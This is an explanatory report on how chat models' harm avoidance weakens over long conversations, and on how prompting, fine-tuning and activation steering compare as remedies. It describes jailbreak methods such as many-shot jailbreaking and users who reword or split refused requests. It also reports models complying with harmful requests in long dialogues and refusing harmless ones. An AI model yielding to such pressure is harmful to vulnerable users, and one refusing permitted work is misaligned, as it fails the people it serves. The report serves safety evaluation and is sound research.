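# Why AI Chat Models Avoid Harm Less Reliably in Long Conversations, and How Prompting, Training and Steering Compare as Remedies

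## How a chat model is kept from causing harm, and what a long conversation changes

A chat model is a language model that a company has trained to answer messages as an assistant. Companies also train these models to avoid harm, which includes refusing harmful requests, following safety instructions and responding safely to users at risk. A model may do this less reliably after many messages than at the start of a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in ChatGPT in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), saying that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

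On the day the statement appeared, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him in planning his death (O'Brien and Ortutay, *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, 2025). OpenAI said it wrote the statement because of several recent cases of people turning to ChatGPT in acute crises.

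The statement gives no figure for the loss. A study that came out the same day, which O'Brien and Ortutay also covered, gives some idea of reliability before that loss. Ryan McBain of the research institute RAND and his co-authors put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. All three regularly refused the six highest-risk questions, although ChatGPT consistently answered some that were only slightly more indirect. The researchers did not try back-and-forth conversation, so their result applies only to short exchanges. OpenAI has since reported, according to The Decoder, that an updated GPT-5 is over 95 percent reliable in longer and harder conversations, and OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes further work on risk that emerges over time. A single percentage does not show whether reliability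 still falls with length, or from what level. Families were still pursuing their lawsuits in a San Francisco court in December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

### The transcript is input

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. The model's weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine these probabilities.

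Special tokens divide a chat into stretches of text with different roles. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) describes what training teaches a model about each role. Text in the system role, called the system prompt, comes before the conversation. Whoever deploys the model supplies it to set out how the model should behave. The model learns to treat this text as authoritative because the training examples show it following system prompts, none of which demands something bad. Text in the user role comes from outside and may contain anything, including harmful requests and typing errors. Text in the assistant role is the model's own, which training improves. A turn is one message, and a round is one user message with the model's reply.

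The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The system prompt, every message so far and the reply in progress all count towards this limit. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the company's newer Claude models have a window of one million tokens and its other models 200,000. A million tokens is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*.

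The model keeps no memory of the conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the application sends the model the entire transcript again, including the system prompt. An earlier refusal therefore reaches the model only as text in that transcript. Providers store some of the computation on earlier text to save money, but Anthropic notes that the stored tokens still take up space in the context window.

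The same weights produce the first reply and the three-hundredth, so OpenAI's statement cannot refer to a change in the weights. Training can have a weaker effect on behaviour when the input is different and much longer. Any decay must therefore come from the transcript and how the model processes it.

A very long conversation may no longer fit in the model's context window. Some chat interfaces then drop the oldest messages first. Others use what Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model writes a summary of the conversation that replaces the original text. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose details. If a user disclosed suicidal thoughts early on and the disclosure was dropped from the window or left out of the summary, the model could not take it into account. This failure is different from the one OpenAI described, and strengthening the model's resistance would not fix it.

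### Attention and activations

The model processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has an activation, a vector (an ordered list) of thousands of numbers that represents what the model has computed about the token so far. Each layer updates these vectors, and the model uses the last layer's vector to compute the probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the step within a layer that moves information between tokens. For the token in hand, the model computes a score s for itself and for each earlier token, and turns the scores into weights:

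wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The model then adds up information from all these tokens in proportion to their weights. These attention weights are computed anew for each input, unlike the weights that training sets. A layer runs many such calculations in parallel, each with its own scores.

Attention weights always sum to one, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a finite "attention budget" that every new token depletes a little, and notes that n tokens create n² pairwise relationships for the model to capture. Anthropic observes that all models recall information from the context less accurately as it grows, though the decline is gradual and gentler in some models than in others.

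A rough calculation shows how much the competition could dilute a system prompt. Anthropic's illustrative coding session has a system prompt of 4,200 tokens in a window of 200,000. Once the conversation has added another 4,200 tokens, the prompt makes up half of the text, and when the window is full it makes up 2.1 percent. Attention need not follow the share of text, because the model can learn to give system tokens high scores. If each prompt token always drew ten times the weight of any other token, the prompt's share of attention would start at 91 percent in the shorter transcript and still drop to 18 percent in the full one. A constant preference therefore slows the dilution, but the preference would have to grow with the transcript to stop it. Measurements are needed to establish whether real models behave this way and how much attention an instruction needs in order to work, since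 18 percent could be enough.

Activations also matter here because anyone who runs the model can record these vectors at a chosen layer and change them before the next layer uses them.

### Three ways to instil harm avoidance

Some safeguards sit outside the model, such as the classifiers OpenAI uses to block replies that go against the model's training. A developer can also change what the model itself produces by changing the text it receives, its weights, or its activations.

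A system prompt changes the text the model reads. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on building a family of openly available models, includes one that makes the model a cheerful meal planner for a busy family, with rules about budget, leftovers and weekday cooking. A deployer worried about eating disorders could add a line telling the model to stop planning and suggest a doctor if a user asks for a dangerously low calorie target. Such a line takes effect at once and requires no access to the model's internals. But it affects the reply only through attention, as later tokens draw on the tokens of the instruction.

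Safety fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on examples of safe behaviour, after it has learned to predict text in general. Developers may adjust the weights to make a desired reply to a request more probable, or have people compare two replies and train the model towards the better one. For example, OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and shift into supportive language, so that a user who writes about wanting to hurt themselves receives acknowledgement and a pointer to help. The models don't need an instruction in the context to do this.

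Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) describe the common method in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. Researchers run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at one chosen layer for the last token of each prompt, and average the activations within each set. The difference between the two averages is a direction, d, that separates harmful from harmless requests. During a conversation, software replaces the activation v at that layer with v + m·d, where the number m sets the strength of the change. With the right sign, the change makes the model respond as though the request were harmful, so a model with safety training tends to refuse. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering usually works at only one layer or a few, and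 that too large an m moves the activations outside the range where its effect is predictable.

### What to expect as the transcript grows

Because these methods act in different places, they may well behave differently over a long conversation, but any such prediction needs to be tested.

The system prompt looks the most vulnerable to a long conversation because, by the arithmetic above, its share of attention should shrink as text accumulates after it. Developers can train models to keep following it. For Llama 3, Meta asked human raters to write their own system prompts, converse with the models, and judge how consistently the models followed the instructions as the conversation went on. Meta then used those judgements in training. A model with enough such practice might learn to attend to the system prompt however far back it is.

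Fine-tuned weights are not diluted in this way, but the worry is that they learned from short exchanges. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the average example in its main "helpfulness" mix of fine-tuning data had 4.7 turns and 846 tokens, less than one percent of the models' final 128,000-token window. Long-context examples made up 0.11 percent of the mix. Most of these were synthetic, because human annotators find texts that long too tedious to read, and they covered questions about long documents, summaries and code. Examples in public data sets are also short. *When Long Helps Short* (2025) puts the average at 568 tokens in UltraChat and 1,759 in the Tulu 2 mixture. There is less evidence about safety data specifically, but *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which deals with models that take images as well as text, describes the existing safety sets in its field as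 single-turn and offers 11,270 multi-turn dialogues.

The training may still work in long conversations. When Meta's researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on short examples alone, the model lost much of the long-context ability it had gained earlier, but making just 0.1% of the examples long gave the best balance between short- and long-context performance. In the later stage of training, where the model learns from comparisons between replies, short examples alone did not harm long-context performance. A small number of long examples can therefore help a lot, at least for skills such as answering questions about a document. Refusing may or may not generalise as easily, and *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) poses the research question of whether behaviour learned from single-turn data fails as context accumulates. Llama 3 dates from 2024, and developers may well have lengthened their training conversations since.

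The contents of the transcript are a second reason for doubt about the weights. Language models pick up patterns from their input, which is called in-context learning. For example, a few English words with their French translations are enough to make a model translate the next word. This ability can also work against safety training. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests until the model continues the pattern, and the effect grows with the number of examples according to a power law. An ordinary conversation has no planted examples, but it does contain the model's own earlier replies. If the model has already made concessions in some of them, they too may count as evidence of how this assistant behaves. Because the assistant text in training is nearly always well behaved, the model has probably had little practice recovering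 from a transcript where it is not.

Steering seems the least exposed to length. The software adds the same vector at every new token, so the push is as strong at token 100,000 as at token 100, and it doesn't rely on an instruction that the rest of the text could crowd out. But in the model that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to their data, steering shifts the odds of a behaviour by a fixed amount, while each further example in the context adds evidence. If the conversation keeps supplying evidence for the unwanted behaviour, steering against it should only delay the change. Their tests used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, and yes-or-no questions about personality with at most 128 examples in the context, which is quite different from a months-long exchange with a distressed user. The prediction is still useful because it depends on why the chat model fails. Steering should hold up at any length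 if the system prompt has lost influence, but only delay the failure if the transcript has accumulated evidence for another way of behaving.

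## What counts as decay and how it is measured

Researchers report that a model's safety erodes, collapses or drifts in long conversations, but they base this on different measurements, some of which would give the same result for a model whose behaviour never changed. Strictly defined, decay is a fall in harm avoidance on a fixed test request as the conversation before it grows. To measure it, a researcher cuts off a recorded conversation after t rounds, adds the test request as the next user message and scores the reply. Repeating this with many requests and conversations gives A(t), the share of replies that avoid harm. The model, system prompt and requests stay the same, so only the history can account for a difference between A(0), the score in a fresh chat, and A(50). The model has decayed if A(50) is lower than A(0) by more than chance would explain.

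A low score in long conversations does not by itself show decay, since the model may do just as badly in a fresh chat. A model that avoids harm in 60 percent of its replies at the start and 58 percent after 100 rounds has barely decayed. Another that falls from 99 to 80 percent has decayed a lot but is still safer at both points. The first model needs better safety training overall, and a remedy aimed at long conversations would help it little.

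### Repeated chances to fail

A long conversation also gives a model more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply 2 percent of the time, whether the reply is its first or its fiftieth. A(t) is flat at 98 percent, so there is no decay. If the failures are independent of one another, the chance of at least one in 50 replies is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

or about 64 percent. For 10 replies it is 18 percent and for 100 replies 87 percent, so a graph of these figures against length looks like a steep loss of safety. A model whose failure rate climbs evenly from 1 percent at the first reply to 3 percent at the fiftieth does decay, and it also fails at least once in 64 percent of 50-reply conversations. The share of conversations with any failure cannot separate the two. That share still matters, because one bad reply can be enough to harm a user in crisis, but a remedy for decay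 would leave the steady model exactly where it was.

Independence between turns is a strong assumption. If 2 percent of users ask for something the model always gets wrong, and the rest never ask for anything it gets wrong, only 2 percent of conversations contain a failure, however long they run.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses a standard tool for telling constant risk from rising risk, the hazard. If T is the round of the first failure, the hazard is

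h(t) = Pr(T = t | T ≥ t)

the probability of a first failure at round t given none before it. For the model with the steady 2 percent rate the hazard is flat, even though the cumulative figure climbs. In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), where agents had to hold out against eating something over 20 simulated minutes, the curves took several shapes. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and nearly flat. Qwen3-235B's failures bunched in the first two or three minutes, and Llama-3.1-8B had an early peak and another rise after minute 14. Only a late rise looks like decay. Even a hazard curve can mislead, though, because a conversation drops out after its first failure. The conversations left at round 40 tend to be the easy ones, so the hazard may fall while the model's reliability on any given request stays the same or gets worse.

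Published safety scores count failures in different ways. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes simulated users who push the model over extended conversations about self-harm and other topics, and scores the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. The self-harm score was 91.3 percent. If failures were independent, about 60 percent of ten-reply conversations would contain at least one noncompliant message at that rate. The score doesn't show whether later messages were worse than earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows an attacker n attempts and counts the model as safe only if it withstands all of them, so the score can only fall or stay level as n grows, even if the model's behavior doesn't decay.

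The choice of measure can change the apparent trend. *TAF-MED* (2026) sent three successive user messages to several models in 4,000 conversations about self-treatment. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4 percent after the first message to 63.0 percent after the second, then fell to 53.1 percent after the third. The share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which reached 71.6 percent, cannot fall as a conversation continues. The three messages also differed from one another, so the jump after the second may come from what the user asked as much as from the conversation history.

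### Users who adapt and models that get worse at everything

A user whose request is refused may reword it, give a sympathetic reason for it or split it into innocent-looking parts. By round 20 the model faces a different and probably harder request than at round 1. *SaFeR-Steer* attributes the drop in its own multi-turn tests to longer conversations and stronger attacks together. A researcher can sometimes separate the two effects by sending the round-20 wording to the model in a fresh chat. If the model complies there too, the history made no difference. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, instead scored the simulated user's messages separately from the model's.

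Adaptive pressure does not always weaken a model's refusals. In *ADVERSA* (2026), conversations in which a persistent attacker never succeeded varied at first and then converged on refusal. This suggests that an attacker's earlier attempts can make a model more likely to refuse later ones, though the result excludes conversations in which the attack worked.

Long inputs can also make a model worse at tasks unrelated to safety. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, 2025) gave 15 models the same instructions either all at once or spread over several messages. Average performance on six ordinary tasks was 39 percent lower when the instructions were spread out, mostly because results became less reliable. The models guessed at missing details early on and then stuck to their guesses. A model might lose track of a safety rule for the same reason, even if its safety training had not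 failed.

Harmless requests at the same points in the conversation are the natural control for a general decline in competence. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tested how models answer children, included such requests. Over successive follow-up questions, replies to harmless prompts stayed about as good, while several models' replies about self-harm, health, family and sexual content got steadily worse. A general decline would not produce that pattern, although sensitive questions may be harder to answer well.

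### Test designs

The fixed probe is the design closest to the definition. The researcher inserts the same test request at different points of the same conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) generated dialogues of over 100 rounds and cut each one at ten evenly spaced points, from an empty history to the full dialogue. After each cut they added questions from several test sets, including one that mixes unsafe requests ("How do I kill my neighbor?") with safe ones that sound alike ("How do I kill a python script?"). Because they asked the same questions at every history length, harder questions can't explain a change in the score. They object to letting two models talk to each other instead, as in Kenneth Li and co-authors' 2024 benchmark of instruction drift, because this mixes the effect of length with the effect of the models on each other.

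A probe question could itself disturb the conversation. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by copying the state of long coding sessions at chosen points, asking the question only in the copy, then discarding the copy. It also ran every question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure. In the session studied most closely, the model was further from its usual assistant manner after real history than after filler at every point, by an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 3. The shift was already present at the earliest point measured and did not build up steadily. A test comparing only a fresh chat with a very long one would have shown the same shift and wrongly suggested that it grew with length.

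Fixed probes make a request without any lead-up, whereas people in real conversations work up to it. Simulated users, usually played by another language model, can respond to what the tested model says. OpenAI moved to them partly because its earlier fixed dialogues no longer separated good models from better ones. The drawback is that each model gets a different conversation. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) add in *Beyond Simulations* that it is unknown how well simulated test sets for mental health reflect the way people actually write. Most of them work at Slingshot AI, a mental health company.

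Researchers can also replay a recorded transcript and change one part of it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Scores on ordinary tasks rose by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the edit also shortened the text, they took a subset of conversations and repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. In that subset, scores rose by 0.069 with the short replacements and 0.068 with the long ones, which means that the content of the earlier replies lowered the scores, rather than their length. The same method could directly test whether a model's past concessions weaken its later refusals, but Li and colleagues did not apply it to safety. It also can't show how a real user would have reacted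 to different replies.

Replaying transcripts from older models is a harder test. Anthropic had its models continue real conversations about suicide and self-harm that earlier Claude models had sometimes handled badly. Because the model reads the earlier replies as its own, it has to change direction to respond well. Claude Opus 4.5 responded well in 91 percent of cases and Opus 4.1 in 36 percent. OpenAI likewise seeds very long test conversations with past models' undesired behaviour. These tests measure how well a model recovers from a bad transcript, not how likely it is to end up in one.

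Opus 4.5 also scored 98.6 percent on single messages involving clear risk and 86 percent in Anthropic's multi-turn scenarios. The gap of about 13 points can't be read as a loss over a conversation, because the tests use different situations and judge different things, such as whether the model asks clarifying questions. Comparing models on the same test is sounder. Opus 4.1, the predecessor of Opus 4.5, scored 97.2 percent on single messages but only 56 percent in the multi-turn scenarios, so the single-message test showed almost none of the difference between the two models.

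### Length and dilution

Padding a request with harmless text is the most direct way to test the effect of length, but it also makes the part that matters a smaller share of the input. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, tried to separate these two effects in safety classifiers, models that label text safe or unsafe. They placed short labelled samples inside Wikipedia passages, with total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 configurations, the share of unsafe samples that the classifiers caught (their recall) fell by 50 points on average. Recall of safe samples fell by only about one point, so the classifiers mostly drifted towards answering "safe".

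For comparison, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe sample. The text then grew without the unsafe share shrinking.

| Filling | Recall at 256 words | Recall at 32,768 words | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe sample in harmless text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 |
| The unsafe sample repeated throughout | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 |

Most of the loss therefore seems to come from dilution. The 18 points are a rough estimate of the effect of length, because repeating the request may also change recall. A classifier that misses the first copy can catch the next, so repetition may hide some of the loss that length causes. But a request repeated for thousands of words is unlike anything in training, which might itself lower recall.

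Other evidence in the study supports dilution. When Chen and colleagues let six of the classifiers attend only to the unsafe sample and the surrounding template, recall on long texts rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. Letting them attend to an equal amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24.0 percent, so shortening the input helped only when the unsafe part remained. Real chat logs as filler gave much the same decline as Wikipedia, from 68.7 to 27.3 percent.

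In a different task, neutral text did no such damage. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code at the end. With up to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, a small open model answered correctly at least 96 percent of the time. When Liu filled the same space with similar statements about secret codes, some giving the river a different number, accuracy fell to between 11 and 21 percent. Earlier researchers had tried to isolate the effect of length by hiding the filler from the model's attention while keeping every token's position. Liu found that hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, and recommends visible neutral text as the control instead.

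The two results probably differ because the question told Liu's model what to look for by naming the river, while a classifier has to notice something unsafe anywhere in the text without such a pointer. In a chat, an explicit harmful request is the last message and the model answers it directly, so dilution of the request itself should matter little. Keeping track of a safety rule in the system prompt, or a user's mention of suicidal thoughts 80 rounds earlier, is closer to the classifier's task, since the latest message may not refer to either.

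*LongGuard* is thus reasonable evidence that models can overlook old information, but weak evidence that chat models stop refusing. Its results also varied between classifiers. WildGuard-7B went from catching 86 percent of unsafe samples to almost none, while GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B went from 84 percent to 69. Some of the failures were formatting errors rather than wrong safety judgments. At the longest setting, up to 40 percent of one classifier's outputs were unreadable because they no longer followed the required format.

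Chen and colleagues recovered most of the loss by splitting long texts into pieces and flagging the whole text if any piece looked unsafe. The false alarm rate on safe texts rose from 17 to 29 percent, as one would expect when a false alarm on any piece flags the whole text.

### Why refusal rate is a poor measure alone

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested how padding affects refusals by agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. It added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation, and to harmless counterparts, all with simulated tools. The effect varied across the four 2025 models tested. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5 percent to about 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 percent to about 10 percent according to the abstract, though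 the results section puts the final rate at half the original. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until the padding approached the model's limit of 128,000 tokens.

GPT-4.1-nano refused more often in longer contexts and Grok 4 Fast less often, but these changes don't necessarily mean that one became safer and the other more dangerous, because both also got worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on those tasks fell from 80 to 40 percent. Grok 4 Fast's dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and reached zero at 200,000, although its context window is two million. Grok 4 Fast also got worse at the harmful tasks, so it could no longer do much of what it had stopped refusing. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context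 Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that four flagship models gave up on long searches well before their context windows were full, and a scorer could easily mistake giving up for refusing.

In the runs behind the experiment's main refusal figures, the padding followed the task, so the model received a harmful instruction and then up to 200,000 random tokens. A conversation has the reverse order, with the history first and the request last, so the position of the padding affects what this experiment can show about decay. When Hadeliya and colleagues put the padding before the task, performance fell more slowly in the two models they compared. GPT-4.1-nano performed best when the padding was fiction and worst when it described other tasks, which fits Liu's finding that competing material does more damage than neutral text.

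A refusal count can also miss harm that has already happened. Some agents made one or more tool calls before refusing, and for Grok 4 Fast the share of these late refusals grew with the context. They still count as refusals, even if the agent had already gathered the information it was supposed to withhold. The count also depends on the scorer. Hadeliya and colleagues used a language model to detect refusals, but at first it missed GPT-5's refusals because GPT-5 often offered a harmless alternative where other models said no. They had to switch to a stronger scorer with stricter instructions.

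The simplest correction is to count refusals of harmless requests alongside refusals of harmful ones. A model that refused everything after 100,000 tokens would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests and would be useless. In Luz de Araujo and colleagues' test, models playing a character refused more unsafe requests as the dialogue went on. In dialogues centred on the character, they also refused more safe ones, so part of the gain was general caution. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card also compares the rate of safe responses to harmful requests with the model's helpfulness on legitimate ones. For users in distress, refusals are the wrong thing to count, because a model can refuse to talk about suicide and leave the user without help.

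## Evidence of drift over many turns

Over a long conversation, a model can stop keeping to the role its system prompt assigns, lose its usual manner as an assistant, or become less reliable at avoiding harm. These changes can occur separately. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured both role-keeping and refusals of harmful requests in the same models, and found that the models kept to their roles less over time but refused harmful requests more often.

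### Assigned roles fade

The study used the system prompt to give seven models fictional characters to play, and tracked how well each model stayed in character over 102 rounds. The models were small and large versions of Google's Gemma 3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron, plus Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The eight characters included Gaston, the vain hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, and HAL 9000, the murderous computer from *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In half of the dialogues the user interviewed the character, and in the other half the user made ordinary requests taken from real chats, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. Dialogues without a character served as the baseline.

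Another language model rated each reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge of the character's background, on style, and on staying in character. All three ratings fell as the dialogues went on, and they fell further when the user made ordinary requests. In personality interviews, the models' answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the baseline. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used software to find word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from the baseline's at the start, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the character and "as an AI" for the baseline. By the last round, the number of these patterns had fallen by 41 percent. Every dialogue fitted inside the model's context window, so the model could still read the system prompt. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost a statistically significant amount.

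The safety results showed the opposite trend. With no dialogue before the test question, a model playing a character complied with more harmful requests than the baseline did, but also refused more harmless ones. As the dialogue grew, its refusals of harmful requests rose towards the baseline's level. For example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, playing the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, answered a question about how to kill someone painfully at the start but refused after 102 rounds. The character had weakened the effect of the safety training, which recovered as the character faded. The model also became more cautious about some harmless requests. Playing a witch, the same Gemma model helped stage a massacre for a television show at the start but refused after 102 rounds.

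The refusal result is probably more dependable than the dialogue result. One of the researchers checked 50 of the rating model's refusal decisions and agreed with 98 percent of them. On the 1-to-5 dialogue ratings, the researcher and the model gave the same score in only 64 percent of cases, though they were within one point in 94 percent.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the growing dialogue dilutes the persona description, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. They did not test this explanation, but it fits their finding that each model moved towards its default behaviour rather than towards disorder. In an earlier benchmark, Kenneth Li and co-authors found drift from the system prompt within eight rounds of conversation.

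Whether this drift makes a model more dangerous therefore depends on what the system prompt was doing. If the prompt makes the model play a villain, users are safer when it loses influence. If the prompt contains a safeguard, such as the meal planner's rule about dangerously low calorie targets, the same drift removes protection that the model's default behaviour may not replace. A persona has to shape every reply, whereas a rule about calories only has to work when the subject comes up. The experiment showed that system prompts can lose influence over 100 rounds, but it did not include rules of that kind, so it does not show how much influence a specific safety rule would lose.

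### The default manner shifts too

The default those models returned to is not fixed either. Ding and colleagues asked 23 models from 10 organisations the same questions at 12 points in one coding session of 1,242 user messages and 9,643 agent steps. The five main questions were about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" In a fresh chat, most models answer that they have no preferences. After hours of debugging, some name Python and explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer on the 0-to-3 scale, where 3 is fully in the usual assistant manner. The drift gap is the average score after filler minus the average score after the real session.

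Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30. The table gives some of the largest and smallest gaps.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Super 120B | 2.53 | 1.70 | 0.83 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.63 | 1.98 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.35 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 2.37 | 2.08 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
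| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Command R7B | 2.35 | 2.50 | −0.15 |

Kimi K2.6 had a larger gap, 1.00, but Ding and colleagues tested it at only one point. Neither a model's developer nor whether the model reasons at length before answering predicted the size of the gap. The gap ranged from −0.05 to 0.83 among Anthropic's models alone.

The near-zero gaps for Llama 3.3 and Opus 4.1 probably have different causes. Llama stayed close to the assistant manner in both conditions, whereas Opus 4.1 scored only 0.88 out of 3 after filler and so had little room to fall. A second test, which used no scoring model, supports this reading. It asked for output in a strict format, such as a single command with no introduction, and compared the length of the replies. Opus 4.1's replies were typically seven to ten times as long after a real session as after filler, about as large an increase as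 for any Anthropic model tested. Real history clearly affected Opus 4.1, but the 0-to-3 scale did not detect the effect.

The shift was mostly in the expression of opinions and feelings. Answers to plain questions about identity, such as "Are you a person?", barely changed. None of the questions involved a harmful request, so the gap is evidence that context can change trained behaviour, but it doesn't show whether refusals change too. The comparison between companies is also limited because all 23 models read a transcript written by a Claude model, and a model from another company may simply have continued in Claude's style. Nobody has yet measured how far each of the 23 would drift in a session of its own.

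Ding and colleagues repeated the test on all 57 sessions in their collection, this time with Claude Sonnet 5 as the main model under test, and found an average gap of 0.165. When models from five families did the scoring, some found a gap in the opposite direction, and the pooled result was about one percent of the scale. The ranking of the models was steadier, with every scorer placing Haiku and GPT-5.5 higher for drift than Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8. The direction and ranking in the 23-model comparison are therefore more trustworthy than the exact figures, which come from one session and one scorer.

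Compaction did not reliably bring back the models' usual manner. Across 169 compactions in the collection, the gap changed by an average of −0.03, within the 0.08 margin that Ding and colleagues had set in advance as too small to matter. One possible reason is that a model could quickly pick up the drifted manner again from the text that follows the summary. In a separate test of the early part of the session, some models drifted almost at once and others after tens of steps.

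A short reminder helped much more, raising scores to near the top of the scale for almost all models. The researchers inserted two user messages with scripted replies, about 78 tokens in total, between the history and the test question. The first message told the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences, continuity between sessions or opinions about the user. The second demonstrated the required format, a one-line command. The effect did not fade over the stretches of conversation tested.

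This may not be a cure, because the first message nearly supplies the answers. Telling a model that it has no aesthetic preferences and then asking what kind of code it finds most beautiful tests whether it can follow a recent instruction. Models that had hardly drifted also rose to the top of the scale, which suggests a general effect rather than a repair of drift. On four other strict formats, the reminder improved compliance by 8.1 percentage points, no more than a placebo text that had the same structure but did not mention the assistant's identity. The rise in scores does show that a few dozen recent tokens can outweigh a long history, but Ding and colleagues did not test whether those tokens would also restore a refusal.

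### Harm avoidance under a persistent user

Salmani and Lewis measured harm avoidance directly, over conversations much longer than most safety tests use. They tested three models with downloadable weights: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Google's Gemma-4-26B. Each was tested on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice, such as dosing, that should come from a professional, and one for dangerous information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user, instructed to keep pursuing the request. Llama Guard 4, a classifier from Meta, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

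They count depth in messages, starting with the user's request at depth 0, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply and depth 101 its 51st. In the short experiment, they generated two versions of every message, which gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 conversations up to depth 11, and repeated this ten times for each model and request. This is impossible at depth 101, so for the long experiment they sampled 2,500 separate conversations for each model and request.

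| Model and request | Safe at 1st reply | Safe at 6th reply | Safe at 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The loss is large in every row, and most of it comes early. The average across the six rows drops from 96 percent at the first reply to 49 percent at the sixth, or about nine points per reply. It then drops to about 31 percent over the next 45 replies, or 0.4 points per reply. A test of only the first reply would have missed nearly all of the loss, while a test of six replies would have caught more than two thirds of it.

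It is harder to say how much of the loss is decay in the strict sense, because the simulated user adapted its requests. To check this, Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the user's messages. The share rated safe generally rose over the long conversations and stayed near or above 50 percent after depth 30 to 40, while the model's replies kept getting less safe. If the user's wording alone explained the loss, the replies should have recovered. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history matters, particularly the model's own earlier concessions.

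This check is weaker than it looks because a harmless-looking message, such as a request for the next step, may ask for something dangerous given what came before. Salmani and Lewis acknowledge that the classifier may rate such messages as safe, and that they have not shown accumulated context to be the only cause. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so many of the late failures come from conversations that had already produced unsafe replies much earlier. A conversation whose first unsafe reply is the fourth can contribute dozens more, even if the model's chance of giving a first unsafe reply never rises. Repeating the original request as a fixed probe would have tested the effect of accumulated context more directly.

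The results are also hard to generalise because the design covers only two harmful requests and three models, none of them among the strongest available. The medical request is close to legitimate use, so another classifier or a doctor might disagree about whether a reply is harmful. The classifier may also rate a reply more harshly because the conversation around it is increasingly hostile.

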